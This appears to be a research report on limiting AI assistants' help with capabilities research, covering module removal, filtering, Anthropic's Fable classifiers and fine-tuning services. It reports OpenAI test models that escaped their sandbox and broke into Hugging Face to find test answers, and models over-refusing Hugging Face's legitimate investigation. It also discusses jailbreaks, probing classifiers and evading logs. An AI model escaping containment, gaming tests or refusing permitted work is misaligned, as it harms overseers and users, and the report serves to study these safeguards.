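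Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's score on the kept subject at 5 billion weights didn't fit the pattern at the other sizes, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined the updates. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

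GRAM lets a developer set a model-level restriction for each customer. A vetted virology laboratory would get the model with the virology module on, and the public would get it with every module off. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models also offer different access terms from one set of weights, but they rely on a classifier to recognise each forbidden request. With GRAM, a jailbreak could at most extract knowledge in the core, because the restricted module isn't running.

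The protection is weaker on the developer's own servers. The full model contains every module, so a thief who copied it would have every skill, and an employee with the right permissions could turn a module on. Only a copy without the module stays restricted wherever it runs, which is why Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting modules before releasing a model's weights. GRAM reduces what a jailbreak can achieve, but a developer that wants to offer the restricted skill to any users still needs access controls.

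Simpler combinations are also possible. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a version with the missing material trained back in. O'Brien and colleagues would use the open-book weakness by letting a hosted model that lacks the dangerous facts look them up in a database that the developer opens only to trusted users.

### From virology to AI research

No one appears to have published an experiment on removing AI research skills from a model and then trying to restore them. The closest example is GRAM's Lisp module, which Roland and colleagues included as a stand-in for specialised programming, such as work on a company's private code. But Lisp is easy to tell apart from other languages, and nobody needs it to study alignment.

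The first obstacle is deciding what to remove. Virology has its own vocabulary and journals, but the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was still imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, when it was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A tutorial on fixing a training script could belong to either kind of research. GRAM's tolerance for missing labels wouldn't help, because it depends on the labelled examples sharing something that the rest of the data lacks.

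Restricting a model can also damage skills it is meant to keep. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, every method that hurt medicine also hurt biology, and it hurt biology far more than general subjects. Alignment and capabilities research are closer to each other than medicine and biology are. Roland and colleagues list such entangled skills as a limit on any method of this kind, and their story experiments illustrate the trade-off. When training on restricted topics never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always updated the core, the ratio on kept topics rose to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics rose to 0.89, and an attack brought it to 0.97. An alignment assistant would need much of this sharing because it has to be good at the experiments that both kinds of research use.

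Research skill may also be poorly suited to data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering works for biology when other teams had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust. They guess that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies. AI research involves precise facts, but also programming, statistics and judgement about experiments, which a model learns from all over its data. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a capable model may work out missing information from related knowledge that the developer left in.

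Even if knowledge of training methods were cleanly removed from an assistant, it could still read papers on them while it worked. In Anthropic's August alignment study, agents surveyed the literature before the experiments began, and the agents in *PostTrainBench* had internet access. The data bottleneck that protects a biology model is also mostly absent, because so much machine learning research is public.

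Filtering looks more promising for narrow knowledge that alignment work doesn't need. A developer could keep its unpublished training methods out of the assistant, or put them in a module that only its capabilities staff can turn on. It might also filter out knowledge of how to run training across thousands of processors, because the agents in the August study trained their models on a single processor. Withholding such knowledge would make the assistant less useful for building a frontier model, but would do little to stop the small experiments in *PostTrainBench*, which required ordinary skills and public information.

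Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about alignment and safety testing to make it harder for a model to scheme, or work secretly against its developers. That filtering would make an alignment assistant worse at its job, because it needs the removed material to design safety tests.

### Combining the layers

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no single kind of restriction is enough. They sort restrictions into three layers: control of the training data, training that changes the weights, and safeguards around the deployed system. Data control misses some of the relevant text. Further fine-tuning can reverse changes to the weights, and anyone running a downloaded model can bypass the safeguards around it. They recommend using all three, with the emphasis depending on the threat. Data control matters most for open-weight models, and system safeguards are better at catching a model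 that reconstructs a missing skill.

They also answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to cut out. They reply that raising attackers' costs still stops most of them, because their resources are limited. This is convincing for a small group with a downloaded model, but less so for a thief who has stolen a leading developer's assistant, because anyone with the computing power to run such a model at scale could probably afford to fine-tune it.

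The experiments give the layered approach some support. Filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, and filtering made refusals easier to train. But the layers helped less against someone who could attack them together, for example by combining fine-tuning with supplied text.

Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control as hard limits that apply in every context, which also fits awkwardly with AI research. Their example is detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, which no user should get. Capabilities research is legal and is the main business of the companies that build these assistants, so the limit has to depend on who is asking and for what project. For an alignment assistant, data control can probably cover only narrow pieces of knowledge, and someone with the weights can remove trained refusals. Preventing repurposing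 then depends mostly on the classifiers, logs and permissions around the model.

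## The case against gatekeeping AI research

Critics of gatekeeping doubt that developers should rely heavily on access controls or model restrictions to limit help with AI research. Some argue that gatekeeping fails because people who want help with capabilities research will find it elsewhere. Others argue that it is unjust because a company that does capabilities research itself shouldn't decide who else may. These arguments partly conflict. If rivals can easily get equivalent help, a restriction barely hinders them and adds little to the developer's power, so the objection about injustice is more serious when the restriction does slow them down.

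Much of the debate dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently weakened its help with "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by sending such requests to an Opus model instead.

### Capabilities that spread anyway

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that gatekeeping fails in cybersecurity. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, they write that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". A restricted model can leak, and other teams can copy it or build an equivalent, so blocking misuse at one company does little to prevent it elsewhere. They don't expect filtering training data to help much either, because attackers, like many AI researchers, mostly need general reasoning and programming ability.

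In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) advises assuming that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind Fable. Schneier adds that better software around other models can already give them similar abilities.

A lag of a few months matters less to a criminal than to an AI company. The attackers Zhuo and colleagues consider try thousands of targets and profit even if most attempts fail, so an older model may be good enough. A company trying to build the most capable model competes with others that have the newest assistants. The argument is therefore weaker for frontier work than for modest capabilities research, such as the small training runs in *PostTrainBench*, which a model several generations old could manage.

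In July David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Applied to AI research, this view would mean checking what freely available models can do before blocking a type of request. It wouldn't justify lifting restrictions on tasks that only the leading models do well.

Zhuo and colleagues concede that safeguards might slow misuse for a while. They would also confine the hacking agents they propose to audited test environments, so they still see a use for access control.

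Defenders of gatekeeping can answer that delay is valuable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic argued days before Fable 5's release that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, to allow time for safety research and for society to plan its response. But Anthropic said it wouldn't pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

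Restricting customers produces a more limited delay, because it slows other developers while Anthropic's own research continues to advance the frontier. It could still reduce risk if those developers would have been less careful, which was the concern Anthropic gave in Fable 5's system card. Slowing the frontier itself would take joint action. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

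### The Hugging Face refusals

Also in July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, the company's staff needed to submit many real attack commands to a model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026), citing a second report from Hugging Face, later identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

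Critics saw the case as proof that restrictions burden people who follow the rules more than people who don't. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue went further and called for all defenders to have unrestricted models, especially open ones. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it hosts open models. In its written disclosure, the company was more cautious, stating that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

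The source of the attack complicates the critics' account. OpenAI (2026) traced it to its own models, which it was testing for hacking skill with reduced refusals and without the classifiers used in its public service. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The safeguards did obstruct the victim, but the case provides no evidence on how well they stop a determined outsider, because OpenAI had weakened or removed its own for the test.

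The refusals do show that a classifier can block legitimate work when the material looks the same whoever is using it. AI research has this problem too, since alignment and capabilities teams often need the same code.

The refusals are weaker evidence that blocking would fail to prevent repurposing. Hugging Face needed a model that could analyse a log, and GLM-5.2 could. A team trying to overtake the leading developers would lose more by using a weaker model. The refusals also came when safeguards were unusually strict. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* explains that Anthropic had just restored Fable with a stricter safeguard, which it has since loosened.

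One reply is that developers can exempt people they have vetted. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that developers should replace uniform refusals with access that varies by customer. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack. Anthropic's current Defense Access tier might suit a company in the same position, but approval can take a few days, and this intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's systems in a weekend. Timing should be less of a problem for alignment researchers, who can usually apply before a project starts.

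### Tools for outside safety researchers

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after Fable 5's release, says that nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents. Much of their work, such as safer pretraining or the study of a model's internal mechanisms, is close to frontier development. The essayist talked to friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether the silent safeguard would affect their research, so they were very reluctant to use the model.

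Making refusals visible removed that uncertainty. A user who sees the switch to a weaker model can take the job elsewhere or report a mistake, and Anthropic promised API customers a reason for each refusal. But the company warned that harmless requests might trigger the new version more often at first. One reader of the essay reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. These early problems may have been temporary, but the paper was already public, and checking its mathematics is very different from building a training pipeline.

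Anthropic also defends the restriction as narrow. The company said its targets included pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. It estimated that the original, silent safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those percentages cover all of Anthropic's customers, most of whom probably do no AI research, so the share of alignment researchers affected could be much higher.

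Researchers may not be able to avoid a refusal by explaining their work. In *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an experimenter asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful queries as harmless ones of the same length and technical level. Adding "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The experiment was small and the models are long out of date. Still, anyone can claim a respectable purpose in a prompt, so an exemption has to depend on something the developer can check.

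In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, proposes using identity checks to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the AI research safeguards. When Anthropic described its trusted access programmes in September, it named none for AI research.

Lambert's proposal would restore many of the lost tools. It would also leave a way to repurpose the assistant, because academics do capabilities research too, and any company can use the methods they publish. A developer could reduce that risk by approving particular projects, but it would then have to judge each researcher's plans.

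### Who decides who may study AI

The essay on Fable's silent safeguards raises two worries about power. One is that a small group at Anthropic decided what everyone else could use the model for, and overnight moved AI research from an ordinary use to a restricted category alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The other is that the policy could help Anthropic stay ahead. If its best models speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for other companies, academics and open-source developers to catch up.

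The lead this would preserve for Anthropic depends on how much help the others lose. METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic suggests good assistants matter. But customers whose requests Anthropic redirected still had Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects objections from several prominent critics. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress, and gave the example of researchers developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That work was outside Anthropic's stated targets, so the limits would affect it only if they reached further than intended.

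Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the secrecy strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopoly. This objection is about trust and would apply even if the safeguard worked perfectly.

Lambert argues that science can't advance inside a single company, because researchers make progress by having independent people test their ideas. This is especially true of alignment, where outsiders need to be able to check a developer's claim that its model is safe. An outside team with a much weaker assistant could fall behind the work it is supposed to check.

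The critics' anger was partly about concealment. In his first response, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), Lambert wrote that the policy would have been easier to support if Anthropic had treated AI research like its other restricted subjects. He later wrote that an open restriction would have damaged his trust in Anthropic less than the silent one did. Willison (2026) welcomed the visible version but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Visible refusals with reasons address the complaint about deception, but the developer still decides who gets help.

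Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that the company defends such clauses as standard in the industry. This is a weak argument that they are fair. Anthropic has a better reply to the charge that restrictions mainly burden customers who follow the rules, which is that technical safeguards can also slow customers who would ignore a contract.

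The rule serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to the company. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers that lacked adequate safeguards. But the restriction depended on the type of request, so a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's would have faced it too. Anthropic also cited national security, saying Claude shouldn't help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. That reason better supports restricting particular countries and companies than restricting an American university.

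In July, Microsoft organised an open letter in defence of open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. As Willison recounts, they argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. One such failure had already happened in June, when the US government's order cut off any alignment team that depended on Fable.

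Shevlane proposes letting governments or independent bodies set the rules, which would take these decisions away from a company with a commercial interest in them. Researchers would still depend on a central authority, and the June order showed how bluntly such an authority can act.

Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, proposes restricting the developer instead. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He reasons that the frontier would then stop advancing. That would hold only until another company used the model to take the lead, and the new leader would then have to make the same promise. The proposal does at least cover the developer's own staff, whom public filters don't restrain.

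## Can a hosted service block capabilities research?

An outside user who can only send prompts should be easier to restrict than a thief or an insider, because every request passes through the developer's servers. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to withhold Claude Fable 5's help with one part of capabilities research while still letting customers use the model for other AI work.

### What Anthropic tried to block

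Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives a broader reason besides the worry about developers with weaker safeguards. The company also feared speeding up AI development in general, although it was unsure how serious that risk was.

Anthropic gives three examples of the "frontier LLM development" that the safeguard covers:

- **Pretraining pipelines** are the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model during pretraining.
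- **Distributed training infrastructure** splits one training run across many processors and keeps it going when some of them fail.
- **Accelerator design** means designing the specialised chips that do the calculations.

These jobs matter mostly to organisations that can afford to train a very large model. Capabilities research is much broader, and Anthropic said the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Raising a small model's mathematics score, as the agents in *PostTrainBench* did, is capabilities research, but the classifiers probably aren't aimed at requests for Fable 5 to do it. The same is true of most work on new training methods, as long as the experiments stay small.

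Anthropic's tests gave the restriction only moderate support. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Those are high thresholds, and an assistant could help a rival a good deal without reaching them. The case for the restriction has since become stronger. In a review of the Fable 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Anthropic based that decision on the progress it expected from future models.

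### The silent version

Anthropic's launch announcement on 9 June listed the model's other safeguards but didn't mention the one on AI development, which appeared only on page 13 of the system card, a document of more than 300 pages.

Anthropic named three ways it might weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It could alter the prompt before it reaches the model. It could use a steering vector, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of specially trained weights. The last two change how the model runs, but all three are service-side safeguards, because someone who stole the model's weights could run them without these changes.

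The silent version lasted about a day. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic dropped it late on 10 June and revised the system card on 11 June. In Claude's apps, the visible version automatically passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Through the API, Anthropic refused flagged requests by default, and customers could write software to resend them to a weaker model or ask Anthropic to do so.

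"Blocking" therefore overstates what happens, since the user can usually still get an answer. Opus 4.8 also powered the agents in Anthropic's August alignment study, so a customer sent back to it still had a capable research assistant. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the arrangement from the customer's side. He argues that if Anthropic had not released Fable with these safeguards, customers would have had Opus for all of their requests, rather than for roughly 5% under the safeguards as a whole. This is a good reply to customers who complain about inconvenience.

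### Silent or visible

Anthropic hid the safeguard partly so that it could release the model sooner. In an explanation quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and flag very few harmless requests. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

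When a classifier visibly refuses a request, an attacker learns at once that the attempt has failed and can use that to plan the next one. Developers compensate by blocking more than they need to. Anthropic sets a classifier to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor bypass only gets the attacker into this extra area, which it calls a safety margin. With a silent safeguard, a failed attempt just looks like a mediocre answer, so the attacker learns less from it and the developer can use a smaller margin.

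The danger of probing is real, since the UK's AI Security Institute has published research on bypassing Anthropic's classifiers.

But silence also cuts off feedback from honest users, who can't report a mistake they don't know about. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits complaints about earlier refusals with making Anthropic's classifiers more precise. Without complaints, the company would have less information about its errors and less reason to correct them. It could also widen the restriction without outsiders knowing, because even if they saw that the model had become worse at something, they couldn't tell whether a safeguard was responsible.

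Visible mistakes at least attract attention. The day after the launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the biology safeguard switched the conversation to Opus. By the time the article came out, Fable answered the question normally.

The essay includes the question of why Anthropic didn't also use silence for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if silence is more robust. A likely reason is that the company had put more work into the classifiers for those areas. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic may have used silence as a stopgap where a classifier wasn't ready for attackers to probe.

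Silently weakening answers would probably not have fooled a serious rival for long, either. One reader of the essay predicted that a Chinese laboratory would spend a few hours studying the answers and then treat a weakened one as a refusal. Another replied that a team that had never seen Fable's full ability at AI research would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with. That reply is convincing for open-ended advice but less so for training code, because a company can measure how fast the code runs and give the same job to other models.

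A hidden drop in quality does more damage to research than a visible refusal, even when the classifier is wrong equally often. A rival that became suspicious would switch to another assistant, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted. An alignment researcher could be harmed more, by unknowingly building an experiment on weakened code and publishing the result. Critics also feared that academics could no longer test the model reliably.

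Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for it. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers, says that Anthropic bills for refusals in certain categories, including AI development, even if the model has produced no output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 10,000 tokens of code would cost ten cents. A few hundred attempts would cost a company little, but the charges would add up for someone running an automated search. Honest customers whose requests are refused by mistake also pay for the refusal, and then for the weaker model's answer.

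### Why most flags can be wrong

Anthropic's description of the safeguard gives no detection or false-positive rate. Even an accurate classifier would struggle. Suppose customers send a million requests, and 300 of them are the kind of frontier development that the developer wants to stop. If the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, it will flag 270 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

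Correct flags: 0.90 × 300 = 270

False flags: 0.001 × 999,700 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are correct: 270 ÷ (270 + 1,000) ≈ 21%

Only about one flag in five is right, although the classifier makes a mistake on just one harmless request in a thousand. The harmless requests are so numerous that a tiny share of them outnumbers all the real targets. Detecting more of the targets barely helps. If the classifier caught 99% of them, the share of correct flags would rise only to 23%. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

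| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 73% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 96% |

Anthropic estimated that the silent version of the safeguard affected only 0.03% of all traffic. If that is right, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.03% of harmless requests, even if every flag was a mistake. This fits the company's statement that keeping the safeguard silent allowed very few false positives. But the estimate covers all affected requests, so it doesn't show how many came from people building frontier models.

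The same caution applies to the current, visible version. Anthropic's guide lists AI development among the categories that had low volumes of false positives as of September, but warns that harmless machine learning work can still trigger the classifier. Both can be true because a classifier can make few mistakes relative to all traffic even if most of its flags are wrong.

The average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly false flags would be spread among customers. Most customers never write code that trains a model, so they would rarely see one. Suppose that in the example 1% of requests, or 10,000, come from people who write such code, including alignment researchers, and that all the false flags fall on them. The classifier would then interrupt about one in ten of their harmless requests.

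Research agents would face a further problem, because a long task can involve hundreds or thousands of requests. Even at the average rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. One flag can also affect later answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. For API customers who have turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour.

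The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent surveying the literature for an alignment project could conceivably trigger one by opening a paper about distributed training.

How accurate the classifier has to be depends on what the developer does with flagged requests. Passing a request to Opus 4.8 is a mild response, so a service might accept four wrong flags for every right one. At that rate, closing an account over one flag would be reckless. A human reviewer could check the flags, but would have to read 1,270 requests to find the 270 that were flagged correctly, and might not be able to identify them when all they can see is a single request for training code.

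### The June suspension and the repaired classifier

The US government's order kept Fable 5 out of service from 12 June to 1 July, which stopped outside users from repurposing it through Anthropic's service but also stopped alignment teams from using it. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a group of American organisations on 26 June.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the repaired classifier. This is a strong result against a known technique, which Anthropic could train against because Amazon had reported it. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier works against unreported techniques.

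Anthropic adds that government researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By that account, the original problem was a narrow gap in otherwise strong safeguards.

The figure may not apply to AI research. In cybersecurity, testers can check whether a program exploits a flaw, but in AI research someone would first have to decide whether a piece of training code counted as frontier development. A developer could probably still train a classifier to recognise one reported trick, but the classifier might have to block many more legitimate requests to catch it.

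After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale is meant for cyberattacks, and parts of it fit AI research poorly. A jailbreak that takes weeks of skilled work scores low because it would deter most criminals, but an AI company with hundreds of engineers could do that work. For AI research, the more useful measure would be the advantage over existing tools, which is roughly Fable's lead over Opus and over other companies' models.

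### What records can add

Anthropic adopted its 30-day retention rule partly because some of what a classifier misses in one request becomes clearer over many. The rule covers the prompts and answers of business customers, including those who reach the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic also wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it.

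Some customers considered this too intrusive. Anthropic can keep the records for up to two years if it flags a violation of its policies. The Verge reported that Microsoft, which had used Anthropic's other models on terms that left no stored data, restricted Fable 5 internally because of the retention rule. Fable 5 didn't appear in the version of the coding tool GitHub Copilot that Microsoft's staff use. Microsoft also builds AI models, so its reluctance shows a problem with using logging to prevent repurposing. The companies best placed to use an assistant for capabilities research also have valuable research secrets and good reasons not to leave them on a competitor's servers.

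In the earlier example, if false flags fell evenly on all customers, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would get about one flag. A customer with 100 targeted requests among 1,000 would get about 91. A single flag would mean little, but the provider could easily tell the two customers apart by recording their totals.

Flag totals distinguish alignment teams from capabilities teams much less well if the classifier's mistakes cluster on training code. If it wrongly flags one in ten harmless requests from anyone who writes such code, an alignment team that sent 1,000 requests would collect about 100 flags, all of them mistaken. A team whose 1,000 requests included 100 of the kind the classifier targets would collect about 180. An alignment team that used the assistant heavily could easily collect more flags than a frontier developer that used it sparingly, so a reviewer would have to look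 at what the requests were for.

An account might ask the assistant over three weeks to fix a data loader, compare two learning rates, plot some results and test a model on school mathematics. Any of these requests could belong to an alignment project, but the records together might show that the team kept a change only when the mathematics score rose, and used each successful change in a larger training run. The assistant's answers may be more informative than these prompts, particularly its write-ups, which explain what the experiment was meant to improve.

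A careful customer could leave much less evidence. It might ask only for code and run every experiment on its own computers, so that the service never received the results. It could also divide the work among several accounts. A 30-day limit on keeping records makes gradual change hard to detect. If a team did alignment research in March and capabilities research in May, Anthropic would normally have deleted the March records before anyone could compare the two.

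Anthropic's newer arrangement, in which customers store the records themselves, was still in private testing in November with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. Help Net Security reports that eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until they adopt the new arrangement. The classifiers can still stop these customers' requests as they arrive, but there is no 30-day archive to search for patterns later.

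### Changes since June

The restriction on AI development has become less prominent in Anthropic's system cards. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, describes the safeguards with examples from biology and cybersecurity, and the table of contents has no entry for frontier LLM development. Mowshowitz's review of the 5.2 card likewise describes Fable and Mythos as differing mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

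Anthropic has not dropped the restriction, however. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists a "narrow set" of frontier development tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation efficiently on a particular chip. The page no longer gives pretraining pipelines as an example, but the classifier may still block them.

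The stated purpose also varies between documents. The June system card mainly discusses the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The API guide says a flagged request could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A customer who sees only that explanation would reasonably think the rule is meant to protect Anthropic from competition.

Anthropic has extended similar classifiers to a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5, which has no classifier for frontier development. Any customer can also choose Opus 5 directly. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8, the model that answered flagged requests in June, so the help available without this restriction has improved within months. For an outside user, the barrier is more like a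 delay of one model generation than a permanent limit.

The models' own judgement may not make up for gaps in the classifiers. According to the 5.1 system card, the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This finding comes from general misuse tests, and Anthropic doesn't report a separate result for AI research, but it is still a bad sign for any rule that relies on the model to doubt a customer's account of a project.

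Anthropic built a restriction into Fable 5.2 itself by limiting the model's gains during training in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising kernels for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company assessed that the model performs roughly as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills, such as coding as an agent, were unaffected.

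Against users who can only send prompts, limiting the model's own abilities has clear advantages over a classifier. The limit doesn't depend on recognising the purpose of a request, so it produces no false flags. A jailbreak that gets past the filters can't extract an ability the model never gained, although a skill that training only hid might still be recoverable. However, the limit applies to everyone. An alignment team that needs a faster kernel gets the same weaker help as a rival developer, and because Fable and Mythos share their weights, Anthropic can't lift the limit for vetted customers by changing a setting.

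There is little independent evidence on how well the limit works. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of the model, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results therefore can't confirm that the released model stays at Opus 5.5's level. That level is also fairly high, since Anthropic thought Opus 5.5 was capable enough to need a classifier for some of the same work.

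The limit also doesn't affect the general abilities that most capabilities research depends on. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, compared with 45.5% for Opus 5.5. In another of Anthropic's experiments, about 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same setup with Opus 5.5 had finished 26% after 18 hours and made almost no further progress. A customer who wants to improve small models benefits from that coding skill and persistence, and Anthropic's classifiers for frontier development were never aimed at such work.

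## Can fine-tuning be offered safely?

Some outside users can both prompt and fine-tune a hosted model. Fine-tuning could weaken the model's trained refusals or make it better at a particular research task.

### What a customer can change

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The customer uploads prompts paired with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives similar answers. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one.

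In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores each answer the model tries, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. The customer doesn't need to supply example answers. Google Cloud recommends the method for tasks with checkable results, such as writing code, and says a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough.

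Fine-tuning against a customer-written grader suits capabilities research, because so much of that research can be scored clearly. It could also undo some of the limits Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic let customers fine-tune that model, one of them could write a grader that rewarded faster kernels for AI chips, and might restore the skill Anthropic had suppressed.

Customers have few other controls. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, they can set the number of passes over the data, the step size and the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that Google trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The customer then gets an endpoint, an address for sending requests.

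Developers have commercial reasons to withhold the weights, but withholding them also matters for safety. An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so a customer who wanted to run the tuned model privately would also need the original weights, and could then avoid every safeguard in the service.

### What developers sell in 2026

In early December 2026, customers could fine-tune these models from the leading developers:

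| Seller | Models | Who can tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's o4-mini | Any customer |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Invited customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other Gemini 3 models | Any customer |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Any customer |

None of these is its developer's best model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, although the company now sells GPT-6 models. Google added tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for October and November announce no tuning for any Gemini 4 model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* describes Amazon's service as the only managed way to fine-tune Claude. According to Shankaran,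 founder of the software company CallSphere, this was still true in 2026.

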